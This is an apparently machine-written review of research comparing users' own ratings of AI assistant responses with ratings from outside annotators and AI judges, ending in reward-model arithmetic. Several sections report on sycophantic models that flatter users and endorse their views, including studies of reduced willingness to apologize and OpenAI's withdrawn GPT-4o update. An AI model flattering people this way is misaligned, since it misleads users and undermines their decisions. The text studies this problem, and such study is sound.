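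*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges given information about the user with judges given none. Ninety Chinese users, mostly students, planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an assistant and rated each response they received from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,474 rated responses. One judge used a "memory" of the user, which an AI model had written from that user's ratings on the other kinds of task. All the judges in the main comparison ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

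The table also gives each method's F1 score for flagging responses that the user rated 3 or lower. F1 combines the share of these responses that a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI judges with no information about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
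| Copying the user's score for a similar earlier response | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AI judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Knowing the user clearly helped the judge, but much of the improvement may come from knowing how generously the user rates. The memory included the user's average score and how often they gave each score, and Wang and colleagues then adjusted the judge's scores to match that distribution. If a share B of the variation in ratings lies between users, predicting each user's average would give a correlation of √B. A share of 11% would therefore be enough to reach 0.33, the correlation from copying an old score. This would only close the gap in how high the ratings are overall.

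The memory was considerably better than copying at finding the responses that disappointed people. Stronger judges also benefited more from it. On a subset of 20 users, the weighted kappa was 0.34 with Qwen3-8B and 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the variation in users' ratings remained unexplained, and without human outsiders or repeat ratings, nobody can tell how much of that unexplained variation was noise.

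### Feelings

Outsiders are poor at telling what someone feels from what they write. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or "neutral". Six other people and five AI models then labeled the same posts. Agreement between the writers' labels and each group's majority vote ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

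The study looked at posts rather than assistant responses, but it is relevant because someone rating a response to an upset user first has to recognize that the user is upset. In the role-playing study of chatbots, participants' ratings differed between happy and unhappy situations but readers' ratings did not, as one would expect if readers often missed the emotion.

Readers identified an author's feeling well when the author named it, for instance by writing "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the wording gave few clues. For example, one author introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and a smiley, and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Readers also struggled with posts taken from Reddit discussions without the rest of the conversation. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed plainly emotional.

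Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author found 29% of the emotions that authors had marked, averaged across emotions, while other readers found 24%. The AI models found 50%, and their labels were correct about as often as people's were. The models' higher share may partly reflect the use of majority votes. If one reader picks "joy", another "excitement" and a third "love", no label gets a majority. The AI models agreed with one another more, so majority voting would have removed fewer of their labels.

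Low agreement was also likely because there were 28 labels, many of them close in meaning. Li and colleagues suspected that some authors had labeled their own posts carelessly, but had no second set of labels from those authors to check this. Outsiders have a much easier task when they only have to tell whether a user is distressed.

### Requests that leave something out

If outsiders make different guesses about what a vague request means, they disagree with one another as well as with the user, so the gap may be small compared with the ceiling. The gap is largest when all the outsiders make the same wrong guess, as they might with the question about the cat in the hat.

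Outsiders disagree about what people are asking for. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people compared each pair of responses. Most of the prompts came from real users, but the raters had not written them. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

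| Cause of disagreement | Share of divided pairs, MultiPref | Share of divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

(The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, which were common only in MultiPref.) Unclear tasks contributed to disagreement in about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. One unclear prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either.

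Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects people's preferences and not mistakes. The overall disagreement rates are weaker evidence for this than they look, because occasional mistakes could produce similar rates. If four raters each pick the better response 90% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%. It is also easy to think of a reason for a disagreement after seeing it. But inattention is a less convincing explanation for the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

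Outsiders agree with each other more when they have more context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) took vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and added invented follow-up questions and answers about what the person wanted. Agreement between raters rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the added context sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead. This suggests that raters had been imagining different users. Since the context was invented, the experiment can't show whether raters came closer to what a real user wanted.

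In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had three crowdworkers rate each of 100 responses from conversations about film recommendations on a scale of 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the request and the response, while others also saw the user's actual next message. In one example, a user wanted something light but thought-provoking, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and got *The Matrix*. The user then explained that they wanted films by Christopher Nolan.

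When workers could see the user's next message, their median rating for usefulness fell from 70 to 56, while the median for relevance fell only from 71 to 65. They gave lower ratings to suitable films that the user had already seen or didn't like, and sometimes gave high ratings to unsuitable films that the user accepted. This shift toward the user's stated reaction is expected, since Siro and colleagues had told workers to rely on it when judging usefulness.

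The users never rated the responses themselves, so Siro and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction. The correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for usefulness but fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for relevance. For an AI judge, GPT-3.5, the correlation for usefulness fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

Siro and colleagues also report that seeing the next message made workers agree more on ambiguous and complicated requests. Their examples are plausible, but their numbers don't show this. Of the roughly 50 responses on which workers disagreed most about usefulness without the message, 22 were among the half with the least disagreement once workers could see it. About half of the 50 would have ended up there even if disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated. Across all 100 responses, kappa for usefulness fell slightly with the message, from 0.59 to 0.56.

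### Length and manner

The best evidence on length comes from *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. The researchers examined the 33 conversations that the user and the outsiders rated at least two grades apart on the five-grade scale. They looked for reasons for these gaps in the users' suggestions for improvement and in the notes and recordings of the outsiders' discussions.

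| Reason for the lower rating | User rated lower | Outsiders rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Responses too short | 8 | 2 |
| Responses too long | 3 | 0 |
| Responses did not address the need | 2 | 1 |
| Responses one-sided | 2 | 0 |
| Replies too slow | 2 | 0 |
| Tone, outdated facts, poor organization or no clarifying question | 4 | 0 |
| User saw the same faults but still gave a high grade | 0 | 1 |
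| No reason given | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 4 |

In 11 of the 21 cases where the user gave the lower rating and explained why, the reason was length. Outsiders can see how long a response is but not how much detail the user needed or how much patience they had. Slow replies are even harder to judge for outsiders, who read the transcript afterwards and don't have to wait for them.

The user gave the lower rating in 29 of the 33 cases, but this doesn't mean that users are generally stricter. One unhappy user is enough to produce a low first-party rating, while the outsiders' rating combined the views of three people and would seldom be very low unless at least two of them were unhappy. By contrast, an expert gave a lower score to more than half of the Alexa Prize conversations that customers had given the top score.

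People wrote the responses in this study, and the responses' most common fault was saying too little. Users of today's assistants may complain more about long answers, but people probably still want different amounts of detail. Length was the most common cause of disagreement among outsiders in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. In one of their examples, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Since outsiders disagree with each other so much about length, some of the gap between users and outsiders would exist between any two people.

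### Pairs of nearly equal quality

Raters of any kind agree less when two responses are close in quality, because the choice then depends more on chance and small preferences. When one response is excellent and the other useless, even a careless rater will usually pick the better one.

A simple model shows how this affects the gap. Suppose a typical person would find one response better by an amount d. An outsider perceives d plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The user makes errors of the same size but also has a private preference, which varies between pairs of responses with a standard deviation of 1 and stays the same if the user votes again. The outsider picks the generally better response with probability Φ(d), and the user does so with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Putting these probabilities into the agreement formula from the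 shared-answer model gives the first two columns of percentages below.

| Difference in quality (d) | Two outsiders agree | User and outsider agree | User agrees with own repeat vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 55% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 67% |

As the responses get closer in quality, disagreement between the user and an outsider rises from 10% to 50%, even though the user's private preferences are no stronger. Two excellent models often write responses of similar quality, so users and outsiders will often disagree about them, mostly for reasons that would also divide two outsiders. This inflates the apparent gap between users and outsiders when strong models are compared. In the 2024 Arena check, lopsided battles raised agreement instead.

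Comparing the result with outsiders' agreement corrects for this but overcorrects on very close pairs. In the bottom row of the table, that measure shows no gap, even though the user has a real preference and repeats it two thirds of the time. The preference would show up only if the user voted on the same pair again.

Evidence from real ratings supports the general pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers a different task, in which people and AI models classify texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models mostly classified the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. The researchers grouped the texts by how much the models disagreed, not how much the experts did, so the grouping itself didn't cause the drop. Liang and colleagues' experts likewise contradicted customers' scores more often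 when the two scores were close.

### Coding, mathematics and creative writing

*DualEval* (2026) breaks down by task how often two reward models, one proprietary and one public, picked the same response as the arena voter. It leaves out ties.

| Type of prompt | Battles | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
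| Generic | 376 | 74% | 60% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |

Both reward models agreed with voters about 14 points more often on mathematics than on coding, a larger difference than chance would easily produce at these sample sizes. This may be because a mathematical question usually has one right answer, whoever is asking. Many of the mathematics battles may also have paired a right answer with a wrong one, in which case part of the difference comes from having fewer close pairs.

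Agreement on coding prompts was no higher than on generic prompts, even though a program either works or fails. In older figures from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), six reward models also matched votes about equally often on code (56% to 63%) and on prompts that tested whether a model follows instructions (56% to 64%).

One possible reason is that programmers differ in what they want from working code. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare solutions to simple programming problems on behalf of four invented users. On the same problems, the judges preferred GPT-5.1's solutions to those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, 3% of the time for a beginner and 91% of the time for an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained more, like a tutor.

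The researchers then rewrote each problem to reflect who was asking, and had the models answer again. GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 77% for the beginner and fell to 58% for the advanced developer. Its win rates across all four invented users went from a range of 1% to 91% to a range of 43% to 77%. The result depended much less on the user once the prompt contained the relevant details, presumably because the models could adapt their answers.

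These results compare outsiders with outsiders, because no real user rated anything. Itzhak and colleagues also wrote each invented user's preferences into the instructions, so the judges had been told what to like. Six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but the researchers had selected short comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. The results show how much an outsider's verdict on code can depend on who the user is supposed to be, but not how often real programmers differ this much.

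For creative writing, the available figures come only from outsiders. Aesthetic taste contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the pairs that divided raters in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and raters disagreed about which of two nonsense poems was better. There is no obvious reason why users would disagree with outsiders about such poems more than outsiders disagree with each other. The gap could be larger when people ask for help with their own writing, since an outsider doesn't know what the writer is trying to achieve.

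### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

The evidence for a large gap is strongest for personal and expert work, but only when the outside raters are AI models. There is at least as good a reason to expect a gap for vague requests, but researchers have almost entirely compared outsiders' ratings with each other rather than with users' ratings.

| Condition | Best evidence | Who was compared | Strength of evidence for a user-outsider gap |
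|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and expert work | Four AI judges did not beat constant guessing (Balepur and colleagues) | Users and AI judges | Moderate. The test was small and had no human outsiders. |
| Little knowledge of the user | Correlation of at most 0.21 without a memory of the user and 0.36 with it (Wang and colleagues) | Users and AI judges | Moderate. Part of the difference is a gap in level. |
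| Feelings | Kappa of 0 to 0.45 for emotions in posts (Li and colleagues) | Authors and readers, both human and AI | Moderate for posts, but indirect for assistant responses. |
| Unclear requests | Unclear tasks in 20% to 22% of divided pairs (Zhang and colleagues); added context raised agreement by 3 to 10 points (*Contextualized Evaluations*) | Outsiders only | Weak, though the evidence that outsiders disagree is good. |
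| Length and manner | Length behind 11 of 21 explained low ratings by users (*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*) | Users and human outsiders | Weak to moderate. There were few cases, and people wrote the responses. |
| Close pairs | Experts' agreement fell from 93% to 60% on difficult texts (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*) | Outsiders only | Weak. Raw agreement clearly falls, but so does the ceiling. |
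| Coding compared with mathematics | Reward models matched votes about 14 points less often on coding (*DualEval*) | Voters and reward models | Moderate for a difference between the tasks, with no ceiling for either. |
| Creative writing | Aesthetic taste in 14% to 22% of divided pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | Outsiders only | Very weak. |

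## When user and outsider disagree, which of them is right?

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant for a firm email to a landlord who has kept the deposit. The tenant rates the draft 5 out of 5. A housing lawyer rates it 2, because it cites a rule that doesn't apply to this kind of tenancy. A month later the landlord has stopped replying, and the tenant wishes the email had been friendlier.

Which of them is right depends on the question. The tenant is the best judge of whether the draft was what they wanted, and the lawyer is the best judge of whether the legal claim is true. The best judge of whether the email served the tenant well may be the tenant a month later, after seeing what happened. Someone with long experience of such disputes might have predicted the outcome at the time. A study that doesn't separate these questions can make either rater look wrong.

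### What the user wanted

The best evidence for trusting users comes from their complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who collected the complaint about the vegan pasta recipe, tested whether such complaints help improve responses. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and excluded those that an AI model considered a matter of personal taste. Another model then revised each criticized response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers ran the experiment with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B.

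A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the revisions in two ways. It read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as an ordinary AI judge would.

The researchers repeated this with planted errors, so they knew what was wrong. They took responses to 500 hard prompts and had a model add an error to each in four ways. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users lost its condition, so it would delete everyone. The complaints here were simulated and included an explanation of how to fix the error.

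| Responses and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed revision when only the complaint led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% | 81% of 574 |

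In the last column, which matters most, the judge preferred the only revision that had fixed the problem in just 34% or 54% of cases on real conversations. It could declare a tie, so it didn't always choose the worse revision in the other cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count ties as errors, which is reasonable if only one revision solved the problem.

The same AI model's verdicts therefore changed depending on whether it was given the user's complaint. Users had noticed problems that the model often missed on its own. This is more striking because the researchers had already removed most of the purely personal complaints.

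Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models are bad at judging problems they can't solve. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% of the time when it needed the complaint. Revisions made without the complaint also contained more stylistic changes and fewer changes to content, and the judge may have favored them for their style.

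The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look because they depend on an AI model's decisions about what counts as fixed. Human annotators' agreement with these decisions had a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The researchers did not have people check the comparisons between revisions, because they found in a small trial that the responses were too long, and the topics too varied, for people to do it reliably.

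Labeling errors distort the results most when real failures are rare. If the model wrongly marked 5% of successful revisions as failures, then with planted errors, about a third of the large model's apparent failures without the complaint would be labeling mistakes, compared with 4% of the small model's. In those cases both revisions would be fine, and the judge could reasonably prefer either. This might explain part of the difference between 55% and 81% in the table. Labels are probably much less accurate for real complaints, so the 34% is weak evidence about how often the judge was wrong.

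Users can also be wrong. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that agrees could count as a fix because it deals with the complaint, but a judge who preferred the other revision would be right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with a complaint doesn't guarantee a correct response. Their experiment gives good reason to think that users notice problems AI judges overlook, but it can't be used to work out how often a complaint is justified. It also didn't include human outsiders, and a programmer might have spotted the dangerous database command at once.

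Even when the simulated user said only that the response was wrong, the share of planted errors fixed rose by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A thumbs-down from a real user carries about as much information as that complaint, provided the response really was wrong.

### What is true or works

People often ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing a false answer, as the 2024 check of Chatbot Arena votes suggested.

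In July 2026, Arena began to offer a version of its leaderboard that combines votes with fact-checking. For a sample of battles, an AI system extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. If the averages for the two responses are p and q, the first response is credited with a share of the win equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−(p − q)/T))

where T is a constant, chosen so that these results vary about as much as votes do. The leaderboard then fits one set of strengths to the votes and the fact-checks together, with a default weight of 25% on the fact-checks.

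Arena checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. On the main text leaderboard, responses contained five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were spread at random, half of all responses with five claims would contain a false claim. Errors probably cluster in bad responses, so the real share is likely lower, but voters must often have chosen between responses that contained mistakes.

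Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their vote scores, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best fell relative to other models as factuality was given more weight. That by itself is unsurprising, because the leaders on any measure tend to fall when that measure is combined with a weakly related one.

None of this directly measures how often voters miss errors. Arena's post compares models' average scores and doesn't give the share of battles in which voters chose the less accurate response. A voter may see a mistake and still prefer the response because it answers the question. The fact-checking score counts every claim equally, so a wrong date in an aside lowers it as much as a wrong dose. A response with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

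Arena relies on the votes to penalize such evasive responses. Splitting the work this way is sensible because the fact-checker can establish whether the claims are true, while the voter can better judge whether the response was useful.

Fact-checkers have an advantage because they look things up, which most outsiders in rating studies don't do. Users who run the code or cook the recipe may end up knowing more than any outsider, but usually only after they have rated the response.

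#### Satisfaction and success

One result seems to show that satisfied users can't tell whether their task succeeded. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested AI agents that handle customer service for shops and airlines. A largely automatic check determined whether each agent had done what the customer needed, such as making the right change to a booking. Of the 40 conversations that raters found satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7), 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate for all 150 rated conversations was 57.3%, so a good rating gave no information about success.

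But an AI model played the customers, and the ratings came from three outsiders who read the conversations without knowing the outcome. The result is therefore evidence against outsiders' ratings when they judge a service conversation by how it reads. Of the deliberately impaired agents, the raters gave the highest average rating, 4.6 out of 7, to one whose conversation had been cut off in the middle of the task, though a real customer would have noticed that the refund never arrived.

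An AI judge did better when it could see the agent's actions as well as its words and was told to consider whether the task had been resolved. In a larger set of conversations, 40% of which had failed, 20% of those it approved had failed. For another AI judge, which saw neither the actions nor the task, the figure was 33%. The two judges also had different instructions, so access to the actions may not explain the whole difference.

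Bodhwani and colleagues add a small set of mathematics tutoring conversations with satisfaction ratings from other people. Twelve of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 (39%) ended in a wrong answer. The researchers compare this with a 20% error rate they consider tolerable. Comparing it with the error rate across all the tutoring conversations would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether highly rated conversations were more likely to end in a right answer.

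### What serves the user later

A rating given straight after a response can't reflect the response's later consequences. The main worry is sycophancy, which PRISM-X participants tended to reward with higher ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that endorsed them less. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher. On seven-point scales, they also rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments,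 and also found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair conflicts.

This apparently strong case for overruling users has two gaps. First, nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Second, participants reported only what they intended to do, immediately after the conversation.

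The second gap is that outsiders may like flattery just as much. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read someone else's description of a conflict and saw a single AI response. Other readers had judged that the person in the story was in the wrong. The participants were asked to take that person's point of view, and they also rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher, even though they hadn't written the prompt and had no stake in the conflict. Replacing users with readers like these would do little to remove the reward for flattery.

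#### Do users always want more flattery?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite preference. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI model, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided alone. They rated the more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though that result was only marginally significant.

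Two differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues compared a normal amount of sycophancy with less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount with much more. People might like the amount they are used to and find more than that irritating. The topics also differed, and reassurance is probably more welcome after a quarrel than during an investment decision.

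The ordinary model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was sycophantic too, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic model weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without AI.

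Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted a different result, that AI advice would push people further apart. So an expert who gives a response a lower rating because they expect it to entrench the user's opinion may be wrong about that effect, even if they judge the tone correctly.

#### Approval before and after regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's data from ordinary use to analyze more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make a moral judgement or personal decision for them. In some, users asked for the exact words of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged.

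Flagged conversations of all three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The picture changed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had accepted a value judgement that wasn't their own | Substantially lower |
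| User had acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

Users seem able to recognize a bad outcome once they see it, unless the harm is a false belief, because they don't know the belief is false. But the low approval in the last two rows is partly a result of how the classifier identified these cases. It often relied on expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

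The flags are also an outsider's opinion. If Claude calls a user's partner abusive, the classifier may flag this as the user letting Claude make a moral judgement for them, while the user may know from years of experience that the description is accurate. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative responses to the same messages, so they can't tell whether users liked these responses because of the features they found worrying.

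A model trained to apply a developer's standards didn't do much to prevent disempowering responses either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such responses from Claude and generated 32 responses to each. They then selected among them with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest.

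#### Can outsiders see what users miss?

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied when emotional support responses endorse a distressed person's version of events, for example by agreeing that a friend behaved badly. Two annotators with clinical training marked where this happened in 60 responses. Groups of about three untrained people, voting by majority, caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that both annotators had marked.

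The untrained people also saw little difference in quality between friend-like and therapist-like responses. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend-like responses 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist-like ones 2.78, although the friend-like responses endorsed more and offered fewer alternative ways to see the situation.

These people were reading responses to strangers' Reddit posts, so they weren't users, despite the paper's title. The study compares ordinary outsiders with trained ones. It suggests that hiring crowdworkers wouldn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have noticed more or less.

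Even the trained annotators had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their weighted kappa was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for how soothing a response was. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, since some people have been treated unfairly. The study didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it within days because it was too sycophantic. This is the best-known example of users' ratings misleading a developer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no figures separating the effect of the clicks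 from that of the other changes.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment and later said this was "the wrong call".

The expert testers had talked to the model themselves and were rating their own conversations, so this was not simply a case of users against experts, as it is often described. The testers differed from ordinary users in having training and a clear idea of how the model was supposed to behave. Results from OpenAI's standard tests, which didn't depend on users' opinions, had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

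User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored it, among other signals, after the release and concluded within two days that something was wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would still rely on users' judgment but ask for it later.

None of these studies asked users to rate the same response again after they had seen the results. A developer could ask a sample of users a month later whether they had followed the advice, what had happened and how they would now rate the response. Outsiders could rate the same responses on the day they were given. If the outsiders' ratings predicted the users' later ratings better than the users' own first ratings did, developers would have a good reason to prefer the outsiders' ratings when the two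 disagree.

### What is the rater there to do?

Even a developer who knew the answers to all three questions would have to decide which of them a rating should answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in training. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

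The table applies these roles to disagreements between users and outsiders.

| Role of the rater | What makes a rating right | Whose rating should count |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers would have given the same rating | Whoever is closest to the designers, usually a trained annotator |
| Evidence about facts | It is true | Whoever has the knowledge or has checked |
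| Evidence about preferences | It reflects what people actually prefer | A representative sample of those people |
| Authority | It comes from people entitled to decide | A representative group, whatever the designers think |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of the first role. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favored annotators who agreed with them. On that view, a user's dislike of the result doesn't show that the annotators made a mistake, because their job wasn't to predict what the user would like.

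OpenAI treated users' ratings as evidence when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that its test users had liked. The company wrote that user feedback is critical but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". A developer that treats ratings as evidence can discount them for a good reason, such as users' known weakness for flattery. If users had authority over how the model behaves, OpenAI would have needed a different justification for the withdrawal.

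Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only as a random or representative group, and only if the developer accepts that authority. By that standard, arena voters and people who click thumbs-up have a weak claim to authority, because they decide for themselves whether to rate. Their ratings can still be excellent evidence of what they wanted.

Coyne is concerned with ratings that shape a model for everybody. A user has a much stronger claim over the responses they ask for. The tenant is entitled to send a stern email, so the assistant has a reason to write one when asked. But if a developer trained on the tenant's rating without regard to who gave it and why, the model could write sterner emails for everyone else too, which the tenant's entitlement doesn't justify.

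The role raters are given also affects what a low kappa means. If they are supposed to report facts or copy the designers' judgments, disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake. If they are supposed to represent a varied population, Coyne argues that developers shouldn't expect high agreement or use it to check the quality of the ratings. Many of the gaps between users and outsiders could be errors under one role and legitimate differences under another.

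Coyne recommends that developers have each quality of a response rated separately, by people suited to judge it. Experts might rate medical accuracy, while a representative group decides how a model should handle political controversy. Arena's factuality adjustment is a simple version of this, in which fact-checkers judge accuracy and voters judge everything else.

Once the ratings are split, someone still has to decide how to combine them, since a response may be accurate but useless to the person who asked, or welcome but likely to do harm. Coyne leaves open how much each quality should count, but suggests that this decision too could go to the designers, to people with relevant evidence or to a group with authority. Arena's designers set the default weight on facts at 25%, and they could not have learned from the votes or the fact-checks whether that was the right number.

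## What does a reward model learn from outside ratings?

A reward model learns from people's ratings to score responses, and developers use those scores to train an assistant. If outsiders gave the ratings, the scores predict what outsiders would prefer. How much this disadvantages users depends on why they and outsiders disagree.

### How labels become scores

A reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboard to single responses. If response A scores d points higher than response B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

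1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of −log(P), where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses had equal scores, 0.11 if the preferred response was 2.2 points ahead, and 2.30 if it was 2.2 points behind, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in a contractor's ranking and processed those pairs together, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one large set.

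Now suppose that a share p of raters prefer A, and that the reward model predicts a share q. The average loss is

−p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This loss is smallest when q equals p. The difference between the two scores is then log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that a rater prefers A. With enough labels, the difference estimates how often raters prefer one response to the other, not how much better they think it is. If every rater preferred A only slightly, the best-fitting difference would still be infinite.

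Real reward models can come close to this ideal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that when they trained a reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, its predicted probabilities closely matched how often raters chose each response. They expected the predictions to hold for the assistant's future users too, but only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

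### What happens when users are split

Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt want answer A and 40% want answer B, and nothing in the prompt shows which answer a particular user wants. Users vote for the answer they want. Outsiders have to guess, and if they guess what most users want, they might choose A 90% of the time.

| Who labels the pair | Share choosing A | Log-odds learned for A | Users satisfied by the higher-scoring answer |
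|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Outsiders who guess the common reading | 90% | 2.20 | 60% |
| Outsiders who guess the rarer reading | 10% | −2.20 | 40% |

The reward models in the first two rows both choose A and satisfy 60% of users. In those rows, users' labels correct the model's confidence but don't change its accuracy. They improve accuracy only in the last case, where outsiders guessed wrong.

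If a developer tested the first two reward models on users' votes, both would have a pairwise accuracy of 60%. But the average loss would be 0.67 for the model trained on users' labels and 0.98 for the one trained on outsiders' labels. A loss of 0.98 is worse than the 0.69 that a reward model would get by giving both answers the same score.

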